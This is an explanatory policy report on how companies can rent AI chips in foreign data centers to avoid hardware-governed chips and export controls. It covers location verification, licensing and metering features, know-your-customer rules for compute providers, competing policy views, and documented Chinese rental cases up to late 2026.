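# Renting AI computing power abroad to avoid governed chips

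## Governed chips, rented compute and what each control can see

An AI chip is a processor designed for the huge volumes of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most AI chips descend from graphics processors, and engineers still call them GPUs. The companies that build the most capable models use very large numbers of them at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

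Governments have come to see these chips as a way to control AI. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects whose supply depends on a handful of firms, most of them in the United States or allied countries. The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Some researchers and lawmakers would go further and build controls into the hardware. A governed chip is an AI chip with a built-in feature that lets an outside party check or limit where the chip runs, who uses it or how much they use it.

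A company can avoid owning a governed chip by renting computing power from a data center abroad. It might choose a permissive jurisdiction, meaning a country that does not require data centers to identify large customers or report their use, or does not enforce such requirements. Chinese AI developers have rented abroad because US law forbids them to buy the most advanced chips. A company that is allowed to buy a governed chip but would rather not has more options, so the Chinese experience is only partly comparable. In both cases, though, the renter uses a chip that someone else owns, and the chip's built-in feature applies to the owner.

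### From the chip maker to the tenant

Many companies handle a chip before anyone runs a model on it. Nvidia designs it and TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan. A server maker such as Super Micro mounts it in a machine with several other chips. Distributors and resellers then sell the machines, often across borders. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that International Computer Concepts, a reseller in Illinois, set up its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia in 2026. The buyer installs the machines in its own data center or in one where it leases floor space and power.

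Some buyers keep all their chips for their own work, while others, called compute providers, rent them out. The largest providers are the cloud divisions of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Smaller firms that specialize in AI chips, such as Lambda, are called neoclouds. The customers, or tenants, include most startups and universities and some of the biggest AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A tenant can use the chips from anywhere in the world without touching the hardware (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Export lawyers call this remote access. Sometimes a reseller buys chip-hours in bulk from the provider and sells them to tenants in smaller lots, so the provider may know only the reseller.

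Each company in this chain knows little about anyone it doesn't deal with directly. Nvidia knows whom it sold to. The landlord knows who pays for the electricity. Only the provider, or the reseller below it, has a contract with the tenant. Providers also keep good records of what a tenant uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists chip-hours, chip type, network layout and power draw among the data that providers already collect for billing. So the company that would build the control into a chip is at the opposite end of the chain from the companies that know who is using it.

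### Three features a governed chip could carry

Location verification lets a regulator or chip maker confirm roughly where a chip is. Satellite positioning is a poor way to do it because the signal may not reach inside a data center, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a cheat can fake the signal with about $200 of equipment. In the favored method, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with a key that only it holds, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers a second, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than 200,000 × *t* / 2 kilometers. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets its answer in 5 milliseconds, for example, the chip is within 500 kilometers. It cannot be in Shenzhen,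 some 2,500 kilometers away, because an answer from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow answer proves much less, because congestion or a deliberate delay could also cause it.

IAPS estimates that such methods are precise to within 10 to 1,000 kilometers. It also describes how an operator could cheat by using a private, uncongested cable, which carries messages faster than ordinary internet traffic. A verifier who has calibrated on ordinary traffic would then think the chip is nearer than it is. Assuming full fiber speed avoids that mistake but makes the location estimate less precise. Verification would cost little compared with data centers that cost billions. IAPS estimated that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported a larger IAPS figure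 of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

A location check reveals nothing about the tenant, because the signed answer comes from the chip and the tenant's connection to the data center is separate traffic that no landmark measures. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving a US company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. The article goes too far in using this to argue against tracking altogether. Smugglers typically import chips legally into a third country through a shell company, relabel them and ship them to China. A location check is well suited to catching chips that have been moved this way, but it can't detect remote use of chips that stay where they are.

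Offline licensing makes a chip's operation depend on a permit that runs out, but the chip needs no standing connection to the licensing authority. Ansari describes a design by the security researcher James Petrie in which thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each hold a "usage allowance" that falls with every computation. To refill it, the chip produces a random number, the authority signs a permit for that number, and each circuit checks the signature against a key fixed in its memory. The random number stops an operator from reusing an old permit. At fewer than 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 circuits would take up less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

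The chip's operator applies for the license, so unless the license carries further conditions, the regulator learns only that a certain data center wants to keep computing, not who its tenants are. The regulator could renew licenses only for operators who identify their large customers and turn some away. This would give it leverage over providers in permissive jurisdictions, where local law requires no such checks, because their chips would stop working without renewal. But the regulator would still learn about tenants from the provider's paperwork and not from the chip, so a provider that filed false paperwork would keep its license until someone found out.

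Workload metering records how much computation a chip performs and, in more ambitious versions, what kind. Ansari distinguishes a few ways to build it. One is Petrie's allowance circuits, which count computation as they deduct it from an allowance. Another uses a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that goes into and out of the AI chip. This is easier to protect physically, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The cheapest is to reuse the performance counters that an H100 already has. Ansari considers these the weakest against an operator determined to cheat, because Nvidia made them for debugging and they can be accessed through the chip's firmware.

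Unlike a location check, a meter records a tenant's work as well as the owner's, but it doesn't identify the tenant. An auditor would see that a group of chips in Malaysia had run at full capacity for three months, as they would in a large training run, and would have to ask the provider who had used them. If a tenant split the work among several providers, the auditor would see several moderate totals. Software can help identify the type of work. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on power, network and processor data have detected AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but only where the operator cooperated. No one has tested them systematically against users who disguise their workloads.

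### Two ways to rent around a governed chip

A built-in feature constrains a tenant only if the chip has the feature and what the feature measures or permits depends on the tenant. If either condition fails, the tenant has ungoverned compute. A tenant can therefore rent a chip that lacks the feature, such as an older model or one from a maker outside the mandate, or rent a governed chip whose feature works the same way whoever the tenant is. The table applies both conditions to a chip that sits lawfully in a Malaysian data center while a customer in Shenzhen uses it over the network.

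| Feature | The rented chip lacks it | The rented chip has it |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Only an inspector on site can confirm that the chip is in Malaysia | The check confirms Malaysia, correctly; the customer in Shenzhen does not appear |
| Offline licensing | The chip runs without a permit | The Malaysian operator renews the permit; the customer matters only if the terms require tenant checks |
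| Workload metering | The provider's billing records are the main trace of use | The meter counts the customer's work; the name has to come from the provider |

Over time, chips without the feature would become fewer and less competitive as owners replaced them, provided that the mandate covered all the makers worth buying from. But even if every AI chip in the world could prove its location, the customer in Shenzhen could still rent chips in Malaysia. Closing that gap requires controls outside the chip, above all know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which oblige a provider to establish who its customers are and who controls them.

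Renting a metered chip abroad hides the tenant's identity, at least until the provider discloses it. It does little to help a tenant exceed a limit on total computation, because the meter counts the chip's computation regardless of who is using it.

Every cell of the table would stay the same if the company in Shenzhen were replaced by one in Munich that is free to buy the chip but unwilling to have a meter in its own building. The law treats the two companies differently, because the remote-access rule is aimed at customers like the one in Shenzhen. The rule, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought into force on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China and other listed countries.

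### Where the features stand in December 2026

Location verification is the only one of the three in commercial use. Nvidia announced its version, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional service for data center operators who wanted to monitor the health of their machines. It is now generally available and free. The operator installs a small agent on each server, which streams data to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia says the agent collects only machine data, such as utilization, power, temperature and errors. The service also checks cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not for the older Hopper chips, which include the H100.

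On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, previously an optional tool, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software estimates location partly from communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs so far, about the number O'Gara and colleagues give for one leading developer, so the great majority of AI chips remain outside it. Nvidia presents the tool as a measure against smuggling and puts its plans for complying with the remote-access rule under a separate heading of the same announcement. This separation fits the software's capabilities, since it holds no information on who the tenants are.

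A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of verification for exported chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Supporters have since tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on December 3 (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). As of December 4, the final text had not appeared and the act was not law.

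The committee's March version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad or change hands there. The term covers timed location checks as well as periodic audits at the approved site, and Commerce would choose which to require. Rehman objects that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating hardware out first.

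Industry has disputed whether the technical option would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) that Nvidia's own representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia now requires location software of its customers, which makes it hard for the company to deny that tracking is feasible. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, finds that timed checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, are the most workable method. It says they have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and significant shortcomings that have had too little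 attention.

Who would receive the data is less settled. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, describes a process that companies run themselves, notifying the government only after they confirm a diversion. The March text goes further and would require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism still fails, after reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip is where it may lawfully be. CSET would rather make one body responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several resales, and have a trusted third party run the servers.

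None of these versions would cover the customer in Shenzhen. The mechanism has to show whether a chip "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern", and a chip that is still in its approved Malaysian data center has not been diverted, no matter who rents it. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same legislative package, deals with remote access.

Offline licensing and tamper-resistant metering remain proposals. The March text would give Commerce two years to assess stronger "enhanced" mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so if it became law this month, any requirement would come by late 2030. Metering may not be ready by then. Ansari considers it technically plausible but says there are no working prototypes, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, with four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work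 began in January 2027, that point would come between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Until then, the closest substitute is the utilization data that Fleet Intelligence already sends to Nvidia from servers whose owners have installed it.

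## Three views on renting abroad

People who study or regulate AI chips disagree about how much it matters that a company can rent chips abroad instead of owning governed ones. Some expect companies to rent abroad to escape oversight, and to move their riskiest work there. Others would welcome a shift from buying to renting, because a provider can measure a tenant's use and cut off its access. Nvidia and much of the industry argue that foreign rental is good business for the United States and that restricting it would do more harm than good. Most people who hold these views had Chinese companies in mind, and only part of their reasoning applies to a company that is free to buy a governed chip but would rather not.

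### Companies will rent abroad and take the riskiest work with them

Regulatory flight means moving an activity to a country with lighter rules in order to avoid stricter ones. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea to AI chips in an appendix of open research questions. They point out that customers may prefer the compute providers least able to monitor them. They also suggest that malicious actors could exploit differences between countries' rules by seeking out black-market chips in smaller countries. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, take the worry further in a paper on how providers could help to enforce AI rules. Together the two papers supply most of this argument:

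1. Some companies that need a lot of computing power do not want an outside party to check or limit how they use it, and those with the riskiest projects want it least.
2. A company can rent chips anywhere in the world and use them over a network, so it can move its work abroad without moving its staff or building anything.
3. Some countries will not make providers check their tenants, and a few may keep their rules light on purpose to attract business.
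4. Therefore, if one country or a small group of countries requires governed chips, the companies that object will rent in permissive jurisdictions, and the riskiest work will collect where supervision is weakest.

Heim and colleagues note that the big providers' data centers are already spread around the world and that customers reach them remotely, which could make the market easier to rearrange. They compare a country that keeps its rules light to Ireland, which used low corporate taxes to attract multinational companies. They state firmly that action by one country alone would "push malicious actors and high-risk projects into jurisdictions with lower scrutiny." But they don't estimate how many would move, and they call for research on how far businesses will go to avoid oversight and on the elasticity of the compute market, meaning how strongly customers respond to a change in price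 or rules. Sastry and colleagues are more tentative and ask which measures regulatory flight would undermine most.

Politicians in Washington make a version of the argument about China. Representative Mike Lawler sponsors the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to rented computing power. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that Lawler calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the US export-control system and that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party agrees. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, describe remote access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips. Ansari argues that the controls rest on the assumption that someone can keep restricted companies from getting equivalent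 computing power through the cloud, but provide no means of doing so. The administration acted on this concern in November 2026 with the remote-access rule. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes the rule as closing a loophole and names Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of selling such access to Chinese firms.

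The Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips. Their rentals show that renting is a workable substitute, but not that a company with a choice would prefer it. Where they rented is better evidence of a preference. According to Tan's analysis, US law allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips both inside the United States and abroad until the new rule, and they seem to have relied mainly on Southeast Asia. Tan thinks the most likely reason is that the US government can gather intelligence more easily on its own soil. If so, these companies chose their providers partly to avoid scrutiny, as Sastry and colleagues predicted. However, Tan also says that little is known about Chinese rentals inside the United States, so the preference may be weaker than it looks.

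The riskiest work would go first because only the companies most motivated to avoid a meter leave while moving is expensive. Suppose renting abroad adds $5 million a year to the cost of a project. A company that would pay $1 million to avoid a meter stays at home, and one that would pay $20 million leaves. As moving gets cheaper, companies with milder objections leave too.

This reasoning is sound up to a point, but a customer who strongly wants to avoid oversight isn't necessarily doing dangerous work. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, expect that rules in one country alone would drive away the customers who value privacy most. These could include a drug company guarding its trade secrets. A reckless AI developer that sees nothing wrong with its own work might not mind a meter. How much risk moves abroad therefore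 depends on how strongly the wish to avoid oversight correlates with dangerous work, and none of these papers has data on that.

A company's motive to rent abroad also depends on what the governed chip does. Sastry and colleagues expect evasion especially where a measure severely affects a company's privacy or its access to chips. A location check does neither to a lawful owner. A meter, or a license that the authority can refuse to renew, could do both, but these are still proposals and are unlikely to be widespread before the 2030s. Some dangerous work also uses too little computing power for any of this to matter. As an example of work that small, Sastry and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth as many as GPT-4. A company with a harmful model of that size has little reason to go abroad,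 because a meter designed to catch the largest training runs would not detect it at home.

Another difficulty is that Heim and colleagues were writing about flight from rules on providers, such as a duty to identify and report large customers. A customer can avoid those rules by renting in another country. Hardware features "travel with" the chips, as Sastry and colleagues put it, and keep working wherever the chips are and whoever owns them. A company in Munich that rents a metered chip in Malaysia may avoid German reporting rules, but its use of the chip is still metered. The argument is strongest if permissive jurisdictions also have plenty of advanced chips that lack such features.

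### Regulators can control a tenant more easily than an owner

Egan and Heim published their proposal in October 2023, a few months after a member of Congress introduced a bill to stop companies in China from using restricted chips through the cloud. They wanted providers to identify the customers who use the most computing power, and the government to restrict only those who posed a real risk. They advised against a blanket ban. The first two premises below come from their proposal, and the rest come from the papers by Heim and colleagues and Sastry and colleagues.

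1. After a chip has gone abroad, its seller cannot take it back or control its use, and the buyer can combine it with others into a larger system.
2. A tenant receives only computing time. The provider knows how much each tenant uses and can suspend access at any moment.
3. A provider is normally a separate company from its tenant, so a government can require it to check who its tenants are, keep records and refuse some of them.
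4. The provider uses these powers, either because it wants to or because a government makes it.
5. Therefore a government can oversee a company more easily when it rents than when it buys.

The measurement is simple because providers bill by the chip-hour. Suppose a tenant rents 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. Sastry and colleagues put an H100's peak speed at 990 trillion operations a second and assume that training uses about 30% of it. At that rate, the tenant could perform about 8 × 10²³ operations in the month, roughly one twenty-fifth of the estimated total for GPT-4. The provider can calculate this from its invoices without looking at the tenant's code or data. Egan and Heim's conclusion that their approach requires no sacrifice of privacy is fair for measuring the amount of computing, but their scheme would also collect the names, birth dates and home addresses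 of a customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.

Heim and colleagues note that providers can also ration or cut off any customer today, but that there is no legal process for telling them when to do so. Sastry and colleagues suggest making large-scale access conditional. For example, a developer planning a big deployment would first have to submit audit results for its model, and the provider would restrict access if it detected a violation.

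Heim and colleagues compare the provider's role to that of airlines, which check passengers' identities and deny boarding to some, and banks, which screen customers for money laundering. In each case the government relies on a company that already deals with the customer. When a developer runs its own data centers, the provider and the customer are the same firm, which Heim and colleagues say has unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting. If the developer moves its work to rented chips, the regulator can get information from a separate company with its own interests.

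Microsoft has also called for KYC rules for providers of powerful AI computing. As one of the largest providers, it can afford compliance staff more easily than a small neocloud can. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such rules could keep smaller competitors out and concentrate the market further. Microsoft may still be right, but its support is weaker evidence that the rules would be cheap for other providers.

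Egan and Heim compared rented chips with ordinary ones. A chip with a meter or an expiring license would give regulators some of the advantages of renting even when the user owns the chip. Renting would still add mainly an identity check by an outside company and the ability to act quickly, since a provider can cut off a customer the same day, while a license may have weeks to run. Renting is also more practical because providers already have billing systems, whereas tamper-resistant meters do not exist now.

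The gain also depends on what the company would otherwise have done. If a Chinese company buys chips and installs them in Shenzhen, the US government can hardly see or stop what it does with them. Renting in Malaysia at least puts a third party between the company and the chips. The company in Munich would otherwise own chips in Germany, where an inspector can visit and a court can issue orders. Its regulator would gain much less if the company rented instead, and might well lose if the provider were abroad.

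### Why Lennart Heim can make both arguments

Lennart Heim co-wrote all three papers, so he has both warned that customers will switch to lax providers and argued that renting makes customers easier to control. The two arguments are compatible because both depend on whether the provider is willing or obliged to act, which is the fourth premise above.

Suppose the company in Munich gives up its own governed chips and rents 5,000 from a provider in Ireland, under a law that requires the provider to identify and report large customers. The regulator can then learn who the customer is, track how much computing power it uses, and stop the work. If the company instead rents the chips in a country with no such law, the provider could still do everything the Irish one can, because it also bills by the hour and can close an account. But it doesn't have to identify the customer, and it would lose money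 by turning the customer away.

Customers can choose between the two, and a company that wants to avoid oversight will pick the provider that doesn't ask. Egan and Heim acknowledge this risk of regulatory flight in their own proposal, warning that if the United States acted alone, it could make US providers less attractive and send privacy-minded customers to places with lighter rules. The risk is a reason to apply the duty in many countries, but it does not refute the claim that tenants are easier to control where the duty exists.

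It also means that a provider's goodwill is a poor substitute for a legal duty. Sastry and colleagues would have the government decide who gets access and providers only carry out the decision, because providers profit from granting too much access. Voluntary checks also tend to drive the customers regulators most want to know about to less careful providers. And the duty has to be enforced. US banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reporting.

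The United States has some leverage over a cloud provider whose own government won't regulate it, because the provider needs American chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) confirms that BIS has the authority to attach cloud restrictions to a chip's export license. Experts consulted by Tang and Tran called this approach "quite doable" for data centers overseas, because an exporter can make the sale conditional on screened users, approved locations and auditable records. They saw more legal difficulty with chips inside the United States, where there is no export to attach conditions to.

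Heim and colleagues would go further and form a club of countries. Members would impose similar duties on their providers, and the United States and its allies would withhold advanced chips from countries that refused to join. Their model is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and can put pressure on countries that ignore them. One weakness they see is that, while most governments want to stop organized crime, some may not think AI is dangerous and may prefer to have the business. Another is that the threat to withhold chips works only as long as the club makes the best ones.

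### Restricting foreign rental costs more than it gains

Nvidia gave the best-known statement of this view after The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was using its B200 chips through Aolani, a provider in Malaysia. In *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*, Zuhair quotes a spokesperson as saying that the export rules, "by design," let companies run clouds outside the restricted countries. The company said that winning those clouds' business would decide the AI race and bring tens of billions of dollars to the United States. It added that export controls had already handed the Chinese market to foreign competitors and that America could not afford "to lose all of Asia next."

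Tan collects a wider set of objections from industry, host governments and analysts, but doesn't side with them. Tan concludes that if the United States keeps trying to limit China's access to the most advanced AI, it will eventually have to restrict the cloud in some way. Combined with Nvidia's statement, the objections make this argument:

1. Foreign data centers that run on US chips earn money for US companies and keep their customers dependent on US hardware and software.
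2. If the United States restricts whom these data centers may serve, some of them and their customers will turn to other suppliers, above all Chinese ones.
3. Restriction also invites retaliation from China, angers host countries and uses up a threat that the United States could have kept in reserve.
4. The gain in security is small, because many tenants rent too few chips to train a leading model and determined ones can hide who they are.
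5. Therefore restricting foreign rental costs more than it gains, at least for now.

Tan cites projections that Southeast Asia's data center market will exceed $30 billion by 2030, and says that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new computing power on five- to seven-year contracts. A host government that follows US rules gives up some of this revenue and lets a foreign government decide who may rent data centers on its soil. BIS already struggles to police hardware exports, so providers would have to do most of the vetting, and the added cost could lead some of them to choose Chinese chips.

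Such retaliation has a recent precedent. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries majority-owned by restricted Chinese companies. China responded with sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, which are essential for magnets and many weapons, though US tariffs were also a reason. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year. China makes 93% of the world's magnets and could renew the pressure at any time.

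Before the November rule, other analysts cited the reserve argument that the United States could cut off rented chips quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, but could do so only once. The argument has weakened somewhat since the rule. Supporters of restriction replied that the threat is more effective when the alternative routes are closed, because Chinese companies that can't rent the best chips will give up more in negotiations for permission to buy slightly weaker ones.

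Nvidia's "by design" is accurate about the law at the time. BIS could have attached cloud restrictions to export licenses but generally did not, under both the Biden and the second Trump administrations. Tan suspects that this restraint was partly strategic. But a government can change a deliberate policy, as BIS did in November 2026, and the fact that the policy was deliberate doesn't show whether it was wise. Nvidia had begun to change its conduct by then. Udinmwen (2026) reported on November 7, in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, that the company had told foreign cloud providers to get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China.

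Nvidia also said that its staff evaluate and clear every cloud partner before it receives any chips. This check covers the provider but doesn't identify its tenants, so it addresses concerns about smuggling better than concerns about ByteDance's rental, which was lawful and known to Aolani.

The claim that renting keeps customers dependent on the United States is plausible for a start-up in Jakarta but doubtful for China. Tang and Tran report that Beijing has limited imports of foreign chips and in some cases required companies to buy Chinese chips alongside them. They judge that the US decision in January 2026 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 did not appear to slow China's drive to make its own chips. If Beijing wants independence regardless of US policy, restricting rentals may not speed it up much. Customers elsewhere can't easily switch to Chinese providers yet, because those providers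 face a severe shortage of domestic chips to export.

Tan's examples give mixed support to the claim that the gain in security would be small. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. Tencent arranged access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese provider for $1.2 billion. A policy could restrict large deals like Tencent's and leave smaller ones like INF Tech's alone, as Egan and Heim proposed with their threshold. They share some of Nvidia's worry about losing market share, but see it as a reason to restrict narrowly.

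Another argument for allowing these rentals is that they could help US intelligence. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US government can collect information about foreigners abroad from US cloud providers, so it may be able to see the work of any Chinese developer that rents from them. This is a reason to keep Chinese customers with US providers, but it does little to justify rentals from Malaysian or Indonesian companies, which account for many of the known cases.

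The tradeoffs are different for a company that is free to buy the chips. If Malaysia turned away a customer from Munich, China would have no reason to retaliate, and the United States would not be using up a threat against a rival. But the host government would have a stronger objection, because it would be losing a customer that nobody considers an enemy. The benefit of turning the company away would depend entirely on what it was doing, since its nationality is no cause for concern.

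### The facts on which the views part

The flight argument depends first on whether companies switch from buying chips to renting them when nothing forces them to. Chinese companies have rented abroad on a large scale, but under a ban. Settling the question would take evidence of companies that could have bought a chip but rented because of the controls built into it or, failing that, evidence from other industries where customers could choose how closely to be watched.

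Tang and Tran point out that owning hardware can be cheaper and more predictable than renting it, and leaves a company less exposed to sudden changes in policy. Rented chips appeal to regulators because access can be shut off, which also gives a secretive company a reason to avoid them. Owned chips would carry a similar risk if they needed a license that the authority had to keep renewing, so renting could become more attractive as governed chips become more intrusive.

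Even companies that are willing to pay can rent abroad on a large scale only if permissive jurisdictions have enough advanced chips, power and network capacity for big projects. Ideally for these companies, the chips would also lack the feature. Heim and colleagues believed in 2024 that only a limited number of providers could supply the computing power needed for high-risk models. If that is still true, a few governments could cover most of the market, but neoclouds may have since spread the capacity across too many providers for that to work.

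The case for renting as a form of oversight depends on whether customer checks work. A provider can measure every chip-hour and still learn little if a customer rents through a shell company or splits its work among several providers. Opponents of restriction cite the same weakness, arguing that checks are not worthwhile if they burden honest customers and dishonest ones can evade them.

The hardest question is whether restricting rentals abroad reduces the risk or moves it elsewhere. Tang and Tran expect that if renting gets harder while some chips remain on sale, companies will buy more hardware, and smuggling may increase. They also think demand could move to providers outside US control. Heim and Nvidia both expect some of this displacement, but Heim wants more countries to adopt the same rules, while Nvidia wanted the United States to leave the market open. Even with some displacement,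 a restriction can lower the total risk, for example if a company that loses its rented chips in Malaysia can find only half as many elsewhere, at twice the price.

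## Whether restricted buyers have rented instead of buying

Since at least 2023, Chinese AI companies have been renting chips that US law stops them from buying. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, explains that renting was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. A company in Shenzhen that needed more computing power could rent the best Nvidia chips abroad, buy weaker or Chinese-made ones at home, or smuggle in restricted ones, and many companies combined these options.

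### The cases, 2023 to November 2026

The first well-known case is iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that the United States blacklisted in 2019. In March 2023, five months after Washington banned the sale of Nvidia A100s to China, the Financial Times reported that iFlytek was renting them. iFlytek may not have needed to rent abroad, because Chinese buyers had acquired roughly 200,000 A100s before the ban and those chips were still in the country.

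The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips in the United States from Oracle, a US cloud provider, citing two people with knowledge of the arrangement. China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, had sought a similar deal with other providers, and Alibaba and Tencent had talked to Nvidia about chips for data centers that they would run themselves in the United States. According to the trade publication DCD, two smaller US cloud companies declined to rent out H100s because it "seemed to go against the spirit" of the sanctions. ByteDance's choice fits poorly with Tan's suggestion that Chinese firms prefer third countries because US intelligence can see less there.

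Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), a Chinese commentary that draws on press reports, recounts how four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held a total of 80 terabytes of training data. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers in a Malaysian data center, or some 2,400 chips if each server held the usual eight. Colleagues at home had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and testing the training program, because mistakes would be hard to correct from Malaysia. The engineers planned to carry back only the trained model's parameters, a few hundred gigabytes.

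They flew the data over in suitcases because they expected a network transfer to take months. It would have taken 74 days at 100 megabits a second but only 18 hours at 10 gigabits a second, so the suitcases were a stopgap that companies soon dropped. Teams in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai later started training runs abroad from their own desks.

Fudzilla's *Chinese firms get their Nvidia fix in Southeast Asia* (2025) relays a Financial Times report, based on two sources, that by November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the biggest Chinese developers, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. Offshore training had risen steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. TechSpot adds that Chinese firms still preferred Nvidia chips for training because the software was mature and the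 engineering easier, but increasingly used domestic chips for inference (running a finished model for users). Chinese data center staff call this "train abroad, infer at home."

Chinese firms have also rented chips outside Southeast Asia. According to Huxiu, a foreign subsidiary of ByteDance began renting 2,304 B200s in May 2025 in Glomfjord, Norway, where hydropower is plentiful. The order brought in about three quarters of the provider's revenue for the year. Tencent got its 15,000 B200s through a Japanese company. Norway and Japan are close US allies, so neither firm can have gone there mainly to avoid the US government's attention. Smaller and more sensitive customers also looked abroad. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries.

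On July 16, 2026, Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, released Kimi K3, which came close to the best US systems on benchmarks. According to Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote on X six days later that Moonshot had trained its models in Thailand on a cluster of GB300s, among Nvidia's most powerful chips, to get around export controls. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* describes a broader accusation, that Moonshot had also obtained Nvidia's best hardware illegally. The difference matters because renting in Thailand was generally lawful at the time. Neither article gives the number of chips or names the Thai party. Kratsios had not coordinated his post with the Commerce Department, which administers the controls. At the end of July, according to Huxiu, The Information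 reported that Moonshot had signed a lease worth about $150 million for B300s in Indonesia, to train its next model from 2027.

A few days after the Kratsios post, BIS enforcement staff began to review how Chinese firms reach Nvidia hardware overseas. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that they were compiling one list of countries whose black markets move chips into China and another of countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely. Remote use wasn't illegal, so it was an unusual subject for an enforcement office. BIS evidently still lacked good information about the trade two years after the first reports about ByteDance and Oracle.

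Tenants have made these arrangements hard to trace. Documents that Bloomberg reviewed describe how Alibaba used Nvidia chips in Malaysia belonging to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation. Alibaba used a Singaporean shell company, which it owned through a Cayman Islands entity, instead of signing with Megaspeed itself. Caijing warns that hiding the real controller behind a shell to deceive a provider could count as conspiracy to evade the controls, even if the rental itself was legal.

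On November 4, 2026, Oracle dropped a five-year lease with Tencent in Southeast Asia after US officials objected. Huxiu puts the lease at about $7 billion and 100,000 chips, far larger than any other single contract described here. Two days later, Hess (2026) wrote in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot was looking for chips in Europe.

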